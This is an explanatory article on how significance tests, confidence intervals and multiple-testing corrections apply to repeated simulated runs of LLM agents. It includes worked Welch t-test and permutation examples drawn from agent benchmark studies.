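# Significance tests on simulated trials of LLM agents

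## What a simulated trial is and what a significance test asks

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, together with a program called a scaffold that gives the model tools and decides when it continues. To measure how well an agent works, researchers usually score its attempts at problems in an artificial setting, such as a mock shop or a conversation with a made-up customer. The same agent rarely gets the same score twice, so they repeat the attempts. A significance test is a calculation for judging whether two sets of measurements differ by more than their own variation would readily produce. Papers on agents often use one to compare simulated results, with claims such as "agent A beat agent B over n simulated runs, p < 0.05."

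In *On Problems of Implicit Context Compression for Software Engineering Agents*, Gelvan, Slinko and colleagues (2026) compared a coding agent that compresses the long outputs it reads with the unmodified model on 500 software-repair problems. The agent with compression resolved 7 and the unmodified model resolved 19. With five runs for each, a version of the t-test gave p = 0.013, and they called the agent with compression significantly worse.

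Each of the 500 problems is a task. A run, or trial, is one complete attempt under fixed settings that ends in a score. Here, each run covers all 500 tasks, and its score is the number resolved. An arm is all the runs of one agent, so this comparison has two arms of five runs each. "Agent" has to mean the model and the scaffold together, as it does in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). In that paper, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the same 500 problems with a bare-bones scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one, so naming only the model doesn't fully identify what was tested.

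### Where the simulation enters

"Simulated" covers three different arrangements, and a single study can mix them.

A simulated trial usually puts a real agent in an artificial setting. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for one simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, while the simulation charges daily fees, delays deliveries and generates customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The actual model makes all of the agent's decisions, but the simulated suppliers and customers may not behave like real ones.

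A language model can also stand in for a person. In *τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer-service agents, one model plays a customer from a written description of what the customer wants, and the agent has to draw out the details in conversation. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a run on one of τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks succeeds if the shop's or airline's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's replies contain the required information, which a program checks by matching text. *Lost in Simulation* and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) both find that simulated customers are an imperfect substitute for people.

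Models also serve as judges. *SciLENS* (2026), a study of agents that gather scientific evidence, ran each system five times and used a separate model to grade the results. The judge's sampling was switched off so that differences between runs would come from the agent. This addresses noise in the grading but not bias. A judge that overrates long answers does so in all five runs, so the error doesn't appear in the spread of scores.

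In the third arrangement, no one acts in one of the arms. Drammeh (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, compared LLM systems for diagnosing server failures with an engineer reading dashboards by hand. No engineer took part. Drammeh drew the "manual" times from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 120 seconds and a standard deviation of 6.5, based on practitioners' estimates, and discloses this. A test against that arm compares measurements of the LLM systems with an assumption about the engineer. Another thousand draws would only bring the manual average closer to the assumed 120 seconds.

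### Why two runs of one agent differ

Google's *Android Bench 2.0* lists each model's results from five attempts at each of 30 long app-development tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4 tasks in all five attempts, failed 16 in all five, and had mixed results on the other 10, although nothing changed between attempts.

Much of this comes from the way a model writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

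pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A high temperature spreads the probabilities out, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely token. The software then draws a token at random with those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a support agent handling a refund request. At T = 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and refuses with probability 0.019. More than a third of runs therefore start with something other than the most likely step. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.453.

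A different draw may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can lead an agent to make a different tool call. That call brings back different information, which changes the text the model uses to compute its next probabilities. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token and found that they often diverge within the first few percent of the text, then lead to different solutions.

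At temperature 0, the software takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, so runs should be identical. In practice they often differ, and Bjarnason and colleagues still measured a clear spread in scores at that setting. The runs differ because computers round numbers, which means the order of addition can change the result. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 gives a different result if the last two numbers are swapped. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Horace He argued that this is the main cause in a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the post attributes the differences to server load, which varies from moment to moment and changes the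 batch size.

A change in the last digit affects which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show such a tie in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one answer, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In another answer to the same question, "know" was ahead, and the two texts differed from that point on. Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In the most extreme case, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest with only 30 problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the spread on the contest vanished.

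Server operators can remove this noise if they accept slower output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' first version. Researchers who rent a model over the internet usually don't have this option.

Lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores is a bad idea in any case, because it changes the behavior being measured. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At temperature 1, its expected score is 2/3. At temperature 0, it always gives its more probable answer, and the expected score rises to 3/4. If customers will use the agent at temperature 1, a score of 3/4 overstates the accuracy they will get, even if it is repeatable.

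The rest of the variation comes from outside the agent. A web page might change, a database might time out, a delivery in the vending business might arrive late, or the model playing the customer might word its complaint differently. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using recorded or frozen tool outputs to repeat a run exactly. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* counts the evaluation procedure as another source of variation, which matters most when the grader is a model.

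### Five scores

Suppose an agent attempts the same 100 tasks five times and solves 52, 58, 49, 61 and 55 of them (invented numbers). The mean is 55, and the runs differ from it by −3, +3, −6, +6 and 0. The squares of these differences are 9, 9, 36, 36 and 0, which add up to 90. Dividing 90 by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 22.5. The standard deviation is the square root of 22.5, about 4.74.

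The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically fall from their average, here four or five tasks. More runs give a better estimate of it but don't tend to make it smaller. The standard error estimates how far a five-run mean typically falls from the true mean, the value that endless repetition would approach. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 4.74 / √5 = 2.12. It shrinks slowly as runs are added, and halving it to 1.06 takes 20 runs. One paper may report "55 ± 4.7" and another "55 ± 2.1" from the same data, so the reader needs to know which quantity follows the ±.

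### What the p-value is a probability of

Agent B attempts the same 100 tasks in five runs, with the same spread and a mean of 48. The gap between the two means is 7 tasks. The test's null hypothesis is that both arms have the same true mean score. Even if they did, two five-run averages would almost never agree exactly. If the whole ten-run experiment were repeated many times with the null hypothesis true, the p-value is the share of repetitions that would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in either direction. A t-test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.048. If the gap were 6 tasks, the p-value would be 0.08. By the usual convention, a result is significant when p is below 0.05, so a 7-task gap is significant here but a 6-task gap is not.

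Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation of a p-value assumes the null hypothesis and everything else in the statistical model, including that the analysts did not choose which result to present after seeing the p-values. Short definitions tend to omit this condition. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if all these assumptions held, but it doesn't identify which one failed. The agents may really differ, the five runs may not have been independent, or someone may have tried four scoring rules and published the fourth.

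Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the true gap between A and B were 7 tasks, five runs per arm would produce p < 0.05 slightly more than half the time. Finding "no significant difference" in a comparison this small is therefore weak evidence that two agents are equally good.

The most common mistake is to read p = 0.048 as a 4.8% chance that the null hypothesis is true. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values, one of which rules out this reading. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't also be the probability that it is true. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A laboratory tests 1,000 changes to its agent. Of these, 900 do nothing and 100 bring a real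 gain, which its tests have a 50% chance of detecting. At the 0.05 threshold, about 45 of the useless changes and 50 of the useful ones come out significant, so the null hypothesis is true for 47% of the significant results. That percentage would be lower if more of the 1,000 changes were useful, and the p-value doesn't show how many were.

Training does not reliably prevent the error. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and research methods teachers, and found misreadings of this kind in every group.

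A confidence interval expresses the same information in units of the score. With many observations, Miller takes the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as the 95% interval. With five runs, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the multiplier rises to 2.78 and agent A's interval is 49.1 to 60.9. The 95% describes the procedure. Greenland and colleagues explain that intervals computed this way would cover the true value in 95% of repeated studies if the assumptions held, but any one interval either covers it or doesn't. Confidence intervals and p-values are easy to confuse. Android Developers give Claude Opus 5.5 a pass rate of 32.7% with a range from 18.7% to 47.3%, and explain the range as "p-value < 0.05". They presumably mean a 95% interval, since a p-value needs a hypothesis to test and a range around one model's score doesn't specify one.

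The significance test addresses one of four questions that matter to someone choosing between A and B, namely whether the 7-task gap is more than noise. The other three are whether the gap describes only these hundred tasks or all tasks of their kind, whether 7 tasks in a hundred is a large enough gap to justify switching, and whether the gap holds outside the simulator, with real customers and suppliers.

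## How Welch's t-test works on two sets of runs

The p-value of 0.048 for agents A and B is calculated from two numbers, t and the degrees of freedom. The t statistic is the difference between the two means divided by the standard error of that difference. The degrees of freedom reflect how much information the runs contain about that standard error. Bernard Welch published this version of the t-test in 1947. It allows the two sets of runs to have different spreads, which makes it suitable for comparing agents because one agent's results may vary more than the other's.

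### The formula

For two arms with means x̄₁ and x̄₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ runs:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The numerator is the observed gap between the two averages. Each term under the square root is the square of one arm's standard error. The squared standard errors of two independent averages add, so the square root is the standard error of the gap. For A and B, each term is 22.5/5 = 4.5, the standard error is √9 = 3, and t is 7/3 = 2.33.

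If the researchers knew the true standard deviations, they could look up 2.33 on the normal distribution and get p = 0.020. But they only have estimates, calculated from the same few runs as the means. If five scores happen to bunch together, the standard error is too small and t is too large, so large values of t are more common than the normal distribution implies. The t-distribution accounts for this with heavier tails, which get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. To reach p < 0.05, t has to exceed 1.96 on the normal distribution, 2.31 with eight degrees of freedom and 4.30 with two.

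Welch's test takes its degrees of freedom, ν, from the Welch–Satterthwaite equation. Writing v₁ for s₁²/n₁ and v₂ for s₂²/n₂:

ν = (v₁ + v₂)² / [v₁²/(n₁ − 1) + v₂²/(n₂ − 1)]

If both arms have n runs and the same spread, ν is 2(n − 1), which is 8 for A and B. If nearly all the uncertainty comes from one arm, ν falls toward that arm's n − 1, because the other arm's runs provide almost no information about the size of the standard error. ν is usually not a whole number.

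Both formulas need only the mean, standard deviation and number of runs in each arm. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) relies on this to compare the moral choices of language models with those of people in an earlier study, for whom only summary statistics were available. Readers can also recompute a published test from these statistics.

### Student's test and the normal approximation

The older t-test, which William Gosset published as "Student" in 1908, assumes that both arms have the same true variance. It estimates that variance from all the runs together:

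s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

This pooled value replaces both s₁² and s₂² in the formula for t, and the degrees of freedom are n₁ + n₂ − 2.

With equal numbers of runs, the pooled formula gives the same t as Welch's. Only the degrees of freedom differ, and in large samples that difference hardly matters. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, compares interventions on two groups of neurons over 500 questions each. In one case the standard deviations are 0.1994 and 0.0021, and the paper argues that Student's test would be "badly anti-conservative", meaning that its p-values would be much too small. But with 500 questions on each side, Welch's test has about 499 degrees of freedom and Student's has 998, so the value t must exceed for significance is 1.965 with Welch's test and 1.962 with Student's.

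The choice between Student's and Welch's t-test matters most when the agents have unequal numbers of runs. In an invented example, an expensive agent has 4 runs with a standard deviation of 10, a cheaper one has 12 runs with a standard deviation of 3, and their means differ by 8 points. Student's test pools the variances, giving more weight to the cheaper agent's steadier runs, and gets a standard error of 3.1 and p = 0.02. Welch's test gets a standard error of 5.1, with about three degrees of freedom, and p = 0.21. If the more variable agent had the 12 runs instead, Student's test would give too large a standard error and p-value. If a paper reports only "a t-test", readers can't tell which one it used. SciPy's ttest_ind, the common Python function for t-tests, runs Student's unless the user sets equal_var to False.

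The normal approximation treats the standard deviations as known, so it understates the uncertainty when analyzing only a handful of runs. It is convenient for planning, and Bjarnason and colleagues use it to estimate how many runs a comparison needs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how stable models' reasoning is, uses Student's t-test for planning instead.

### A published example

Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (*Insights Generator*, 2026) tested a system that reads the logs of an agent's runs and writes a report on why the agent fails. They randomly gave six professional software engineers its report and another six a report from a rival system, without telling them which was which. Each engineer had 90 minutes to improve the scaffold of an agent that edits spreadsheets. The resulting agent then attempted 100 new tasks three times, and the engineer's score was the average of the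 three pass rates.

The experiment produced 36 runs, but n is 6 per arm because each engineer's three runs use the same modified scaffold. About 86% of the variance in run scores was between engineers, so counting every run as a separate observation would have greatly exaggerated the evidence. All six engineers in an arm also read the same report, so the test compares two particular reports, as Manglik and colleagues acknowledge, and provides little evidence about how much another report from either system would have helped.

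The engineers with the rival report averaged 43.2%, with a standard deviation of 9.95 percentage points. Those with the Insights Generator report averaged 57.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.69. The calculation goes as follows:

- v₁ = 9.95²/6 = 16.50 and v₂ = 3.69²/6 = 2.27.
- The standard error of the gap is √18.77 = 4.33.
- The gap before rounding is 14.17 points, so t = 14.17/4.33 = 3.27.
- ν = 18.77² / (16.50²/5 + 2.27²/5) = 6.35.

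The rival arm supplies 88% of the variance under the root. That is why ν is much closer to 5, what that arm would have by itself, than to Student's 10. The same t of 3.27 leads to different p-values depending on the reference distribution:

| Method | Degrees of freedom | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | none needed | 0.001 |
| Student's t-test | 10 | 0.008 |
| Welch's t-test | 6.35 | 0.016 |

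Manglik and colleagues also fitted a more complex model to all 36 runs. The software used the normal distribution and gave a p-value of 0.001, which they rejected as too optimistic for 12 participants. They relied instead on Welch's test, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 24.8 points for the gap. The study therefore gives decent evidence that one report was more useful than the other, but its estimate of the difference is very imprecise.

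They then repeated the Welch test 12 times, leaving out a different engineer each time. The p-value stayed below 0.05 but ranged from 0.0001 to 0.048, which shows how much one person can change it when each arm has only six observations.

### Shuffling the labels

An exact permutation test doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. It pools the 12 scores, ignoring which report each engineer had, and considers all 924 ways to divide them into two groups of six. The analyst computes the difference between the group means for each division, then counts the divisions where that difference is at least as large as the actual one in either direction. Manglik and colleagues found 12 such divisions, including the actual one, so p = 12/924 = 0.013. This is close to Welch's 0.016, which suggests that assuming normality had little effect on the p-value here.

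The argument is simplest in this study because the engineers were randomly assigned to arms. If the choice of report made no difference to anyone, each engineer would have earned the same score in either arm, and all 924 divisions were equally likely. Agent runs are not randomly assigned to arms, so for them the argument requires that under the null hypothesis both agents' scores come from the same distribution, with the same spread as well as the same mean. A difference in spread alone can therefore distort the p-value, although equal numbers of runs keep the distortion small.

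With three runs per arm, a two-sided permutation test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. Six scores divide into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if every run of one agent beats every run of the other, swapping all the labels produces an equally large gap in the opposite direction, so at least 2 of the 20 divisions count as extreme and the p-value can't fall below 2/20 = 0.10. The minimum is 2/70 = 0.029 with four runs per arm and 2/252 = 0.008 with five. *OPINE-World* (2026), which tests agents on puzzle games, uses five runs per condition in one of its studies and enumerates all 252 divisions.

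When there are too many divisions to list, analysts shuffle the labels at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 shuffles and counts the observed result as one more, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001. When there are few distinct divisions, the paper treats the test only as support for a minimum effect size fixed in advance.

Welch's test has no such floor on its p-value. For invented scores of 50, 51 and 52 for one agent and 60, 61 and 62 for another, the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.10 and Welch's test gives 0.0003. Welch's p-value is smaller because the test assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which makes a gap of ten standard deviations almost impossible by chance. Three runs per agent are far too few to check that assumption.

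### Where agent scores break the assumptions

Welch's t-test drops only one assumption of Student's t-test, that scores in the two sets of runs have equal variances. It still requires independent runs and mean scores that behave roughly as they would if the individual scores were normally distributed.

Both versions of the test divide the variance by n, which assumes that the runs are independent. If several runs share the same saved memory or server fault, they contain less information than the same number of independent runs, and the standard error comes out too small. The formula uses only the mean, spread and count, so it cannot account for this dependence.

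Welch's t-test can mislead when an agent occasionally fails completely, because of the shape this gives the distribution of scores. Suppose agent C usually scores about 60, give or take 1, but one run in 20 collapses and scores 0, so its true mean is 57. Agent D always scores about 57, give or take 1, so the null hypothesis of equal means is true. The chance that five runs of C include no collapse is 0.95⁵, or 77%. In those experiments C appears to score a steady 60, and a typical Welch test gives p of about 0.0015. If one of the five runs does collapse, C's mean drops to 48, its standard deviation jumps to about 27, and the difference is not significant. So in about three experiments in four, we would wrongly conclude that C is better on average. More runs help only once there are enough to include collapses at roughly the true rate.

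I invented C and D to make the failure obvious, and measured error rates are milder.

 

The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, and its results vary with the random seed, the number used to start the random generator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five and obtained p = 0.0016. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) also compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm, and Welch's test gave a false alarm, with p = 0.031. These single cases prove little, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways and some splits will look significant. Colas and colleagues therefore also drew pairs of groups repeatedly from 42 runs of one algorithm and counted how often the test found a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's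 test found one slightly more than 5% of the time, while the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, found one about 10% of the time.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) reports a larger simulation, in which the false alarm rate of Welch's test reached about 10% when at least one arm had a skewed distribution. Larger samples did not fix this. The rate rose less when scores clustered around two separate values, and mainly with fewer than ten runs per arm. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that agents may produce such two-cluster scores, with runs that either succeed completely or fail early.

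Agent scores can also vary widely without any obvious collapse. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), a study of decision-making agents, one model's average over the same 200 cases ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 across three repetitions. As a conservative check, the study runs Welch's test on the three averages from each side of a comparison. If one side varied that much and the other side's three averages were identical, the test would have two degrees of freedom, and the two sides' means would have to differ by about 0.5 to reach significance.

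At the other extreme, an arm may show no variation. Scores near a ceiling tend to vary little. *Testuary* (2026), which evaluates a system that writes software tests, attributes the system's nearly identical run averages partly to how often it reaches the maximum of 100%. If one arm has zero variance, Welch's formula still works, and the standard error comes entirely from the other arm. If both arms have zero variance, the denominator is zero and t is undefined.

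An agent can get the same score on every run in a sample without being perfectly consistent. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time will pass it five times out of five in about a third of experiments. Identical scores may also be copies of one result. In *The Latent Bridge* (2026), game-playing agents always choose their top-rated action, so the four episodes that start from one seed often follow the same path. The paper uses Welch's test when both arms vary and the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, when only one does. When neither varies, it gives no p-value. Omitting the p-value is sound, but the Mann–Whitney test doesn't solve the problem of copies, because it also counts all 12 episodes as independent. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* has a better remedy for models that nearly always repeat their answer. It averages each model configuration's trials and treats the 19 configurations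 as the observations.

### Which test to use by default

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, recommend Welch's test as the default for comparing two versions of a penetration-testing agent, which searches computer systems for security holes. They recommend it because the two sets of runs may differ in spread and size. Five of the six authors work for the security vendor Ethiack, though this advice doesn't favor any product. Jarmak takes a similar view for small independent samples, and adds that if the experiment matched the two agents' runs, the analysis should keep the pairing.

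*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of reporting rules for AI systems in software engineering, instead specifies the Mann–Whitney test for independent samples because it doesn't require normal scores. But that test checks whether one agent's runs tend to outscore the other's, while Welch's test compares their means. Agent C beats agent D in about 95% of head-to-head pairs of runs, so with enough runs the Mann–Whitney test will favor C. That is the right result if the aim is to find which agent usually does better. If the score is a bank balance and losses count in full, the mean matters more, and the two agents have equal means. In the 2019 simulation, the Mann–Whitney test's false alarms became more frequent with more runs when one arm was skewed and the other symmetric. With three runs per arm, its p-value also has the same floor of 0.10.

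Colas and colleagues also prefer Welch's test, with a threshold stricter than 0.05, such as 0.01, to offset the excess false alarms. They advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm, but this warning doesn't apply to the exact test. The version they simulated sometimes rejected the null hypothesis with only two or three runs per arm, which an exact two-sided test can't do at the 0.05 level. Their warning about the bootstrap is better supported. When Manglik and colleagues repeated their experiment on harder tasks with eight engineers per arm, the bootstrap interval excluded zero, while Welch's test gave p = 0.053 and the exact permutation test gave p = 0.066.

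Along with their recommendation, Conde and colleagues warn that realistic tests of agents are expensive, so many studies will have too few runs to support strong claims from significance tests alone. A non-significant result may only mean that the test had little power. They suggest reporting the size of the difference alongside the p-value. Their own experiments use three runs per setup, which can be too few to identify the better one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared pairings of a coding agent and a model by their three-run averages and found that the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

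## Confidence intervals for success rates and bands for curves

A confidence interval for the difference between two agents gives the result of the test and shows how large the difference might be. Agents A and B differ by 7 tasks with a standard error of 3, and the multiplier for a 95% interval with eight degrees of freedom is 2.31. The interval is therefore 7 ± 6.9, or 0.1 to 13.9 tasks, which only just excludes zero, consistent with the p-value of 0.048. If the difference were 6 tasks, the interval would run from −0.9 to 12.9 and include zero. When the test and the interval use the same standard error and the same distribution, p is below 0.05 exactly when the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

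### Why overlapping error bars are not a test

Most charts show a separate error bar for each agent, not an interval for the difference between agents. Agent A's 95% interval is 49.1 to 60.9 and agent B's is 42.1 to 53.9. These intervals overlap by almost five tasks, yet the difference is significant.

Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the agents is significant. The intervals separate only when the gap between the means exceeds the sum of their half-widths, but the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. If both agents have the same standard error and the samples are large, the intervals separate at a gap of 3.92 standard errors, but a gap of 2.77 is enough for significance. When the intervals just touch in this case, the p-value is about 0.006. Greenland and colleagues give two shortcuts. If the 95% intervals don't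 overlap, p is below 0.05, and if either interval contains the other agent's mean, p is above 0.05. In all other cases, the reader has to calculate the difference and its standard error.

MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, repeatedly drew two samples from one simulated population. In a typical case, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so requiring them not to overlap amounts to testing at a threshold of roughly 0.005. The 84% intervals overlapped about 95% of the time, so checking them for overlap is a fair substitute for a 5% test if the two standard errors are similar.

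According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026), the error bars that AI companies publish nearly always extend one standard error each way, often without a label. These bars are about half as wide as a 95% interval. If two of them just touch, p is about 0.16, so a visible gap between bars can easily be noise.

### Ten successes in ten runs

When a run can only pass or fail, the usual interval for the success rate is

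θ̂ ± 1.96 √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n)

where θ̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of independent runs. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal distribution. If an agent passes a task in all ten of its runs, θ̂ is 1, the expression under the root is zero, and the interval is 100% to 100%. The same happens at 0%. Taken literally, ten runs would prove that the agent never fails. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because resampling ten successes can only produce more successes.

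The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true rate θ, not from the observed rate. It contains every θ for which the observed rate is at most 1.96 standard errors away. Its limits solve

(θ̂ − θ)² = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/n

With θ̂ = 1 and n = 10, the solutions are θ = 1 and θ = 10/(10 + 3.84) = 0.722, so the interval is 72.2% to 100%. Ten straight successes are therefore compatible with an agent that fails more than a quarter of the time. When all n runs succeed, the lower limit is n/(n + 3.84), and reaching 95% takes 73 straight successes.

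A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each success rate is before the runs. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, the distribution after s successes and f failures (the posterior) is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). After ten successes and no failures it is Beta(11, 1), for which the probability that the true rate is below x is x¹¹. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a range of 71.5% to 99.8%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. An ordinary confidence interval can't be read this way. The range leaves out 100% only because the method always trims both ends. The shortest range that holds 95% of the probability is 76.2% to 100%.

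| 95% interval | 9 successes in 10 | 10 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (CLT) | 71.4% to 108.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 59.6% to 98.2% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 58.7% to 97.7% | 71.5% to 99.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 55.5% to 99.7% | 69.2% to 100% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees at least 95% coverage and is usually wider than necessary.

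The choice of method can change whether a difference between two agents is statistically significant. Suppose one agent passes 10 of 10 runs and another passes 7 of 10. The normal 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 58 percentage points, which excludes zero. But its standard error is calculated as if the first agent's success rate were known exactly, because the estimated variance of a perfect score is zero. With Beta posteriors, the probability that the first agent is better is 95.5%. The remaining 4.5% is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves in each tail, so the interval includes zero. Fisher's exact test, which is conservative for such counts, gives p = 0.21.

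### How many observations the normal interval needs

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the various intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated this procedure five times with different random seeds. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Its coverage was lower with fewer questions, and the bootstrap interval's coverage also fell below 95%. The Wilson and Beta intervals had coverage close to 95% even in small samples.

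The normal interval fails partly because it has zero width when every trial succeeds or every trial fails, so it misses any true rate strictly between 0 and 1. If true rates are spread evenly over that range, every count of successes is equally likely. With three questions, half of all results are therefore 0 or 3 successes, and coverage can't exceed 50%. The limit is 82% with ten questions and 98% with 100.

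Bowyer and colleagues call the poor coverage "a fairly catastrophic failure". That description fits samples of 3 or 10, but at 100 the error is moderate, with the interval missing 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Their design also favors the Beta interval, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that its prior assumes. They also tested other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good results don't depend on this match.

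Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval for a single agent. For comparing two agents with few runs, they recommend Bayesian intervals for the difference in success rates or for the odds ratio. They also tried t-based intervals for comparing two success rates, which improved coverage but were uselessly wide in very small samples, at more than 100 percentage points.

Miller defends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions and considers bootstrapping unnecessary there unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Based on a planning example, he suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation. At that size the normal and Wilson intervals differ little. For 900 successes in 1,000, the normal interval is 88.1% to 91.9% and the Wilson interval is 88.0% to 91.7%. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal interval works with thousands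 of questions, but they object to using it by default because the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse in large samples, and because nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough.

Their advice suits agent evaluations better, because these often have few tasks. MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, has 75, and Android Bench 2.0 has 30. Running each of 30 tasks five times doesn't provide 150 independent observations, but the simple Wilson and Beta formulas assume that it does, as does the normal one. Such data need a method that accounts for clustering by task, such as clustered standard errors or a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each task.

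### Bands around a curve

Some results are curves, such as an agent's bank balance over a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2. A chart might show two agents' average balances with a shaded band around each. Such a band is often pointwise, meaning it consists of an ordinary 95% interval at each step. At a single step chosen in advance, it covers the true mean in 95% of repeated studies. It covers the whole true curve less often, because it fails if it misses at any step. A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the entire curve in 95% of repeated studies.

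Suppose two agents have identical true curves and an analyst tests the difference at each of 60 steps, with a 5% threshold. The average number of false alarms is 60 × 0.05 = 3 however the steps are related, but the chance of at least one depends on that relationship. It is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%, if the steps are independent, and 5% if they always move together. In the second case, any false alarm would occur at all 60 steps.

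Real curves fall somewhere in between, since each day's balance is mostly carried over from the day before. If the 60 steps formed 12 independent blocks, with identical results at the five steps in each block, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The average number of falsely significant steps would still be three, but they would come in groups of five. Each group would be the result of a single test, though on a chart it would look like a period when one agent was ahead.

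Correlation between the estimates along a curve doesn't always make pointwise intervals much more likely to cover the whole curve. In one set of benchmarks in *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026), a paper on experiments that alternate between two treatments, eight pointwise 95% intervals covered the full curve about 63–68% of the time. Eight independent intervals would do so 66% of the time.

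### Corrections for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 60 steps, each p-value must be below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. The matching band extends 3.34 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it is 70% wider. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% however the steps are correlated, but the band is wider than necessary when neighboring steps move together. In the example with 12 blocks, 2.86 standard errors would be enough.

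Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. With 60 tests, the analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With three tests and p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.017 for every test, so only the first is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant.

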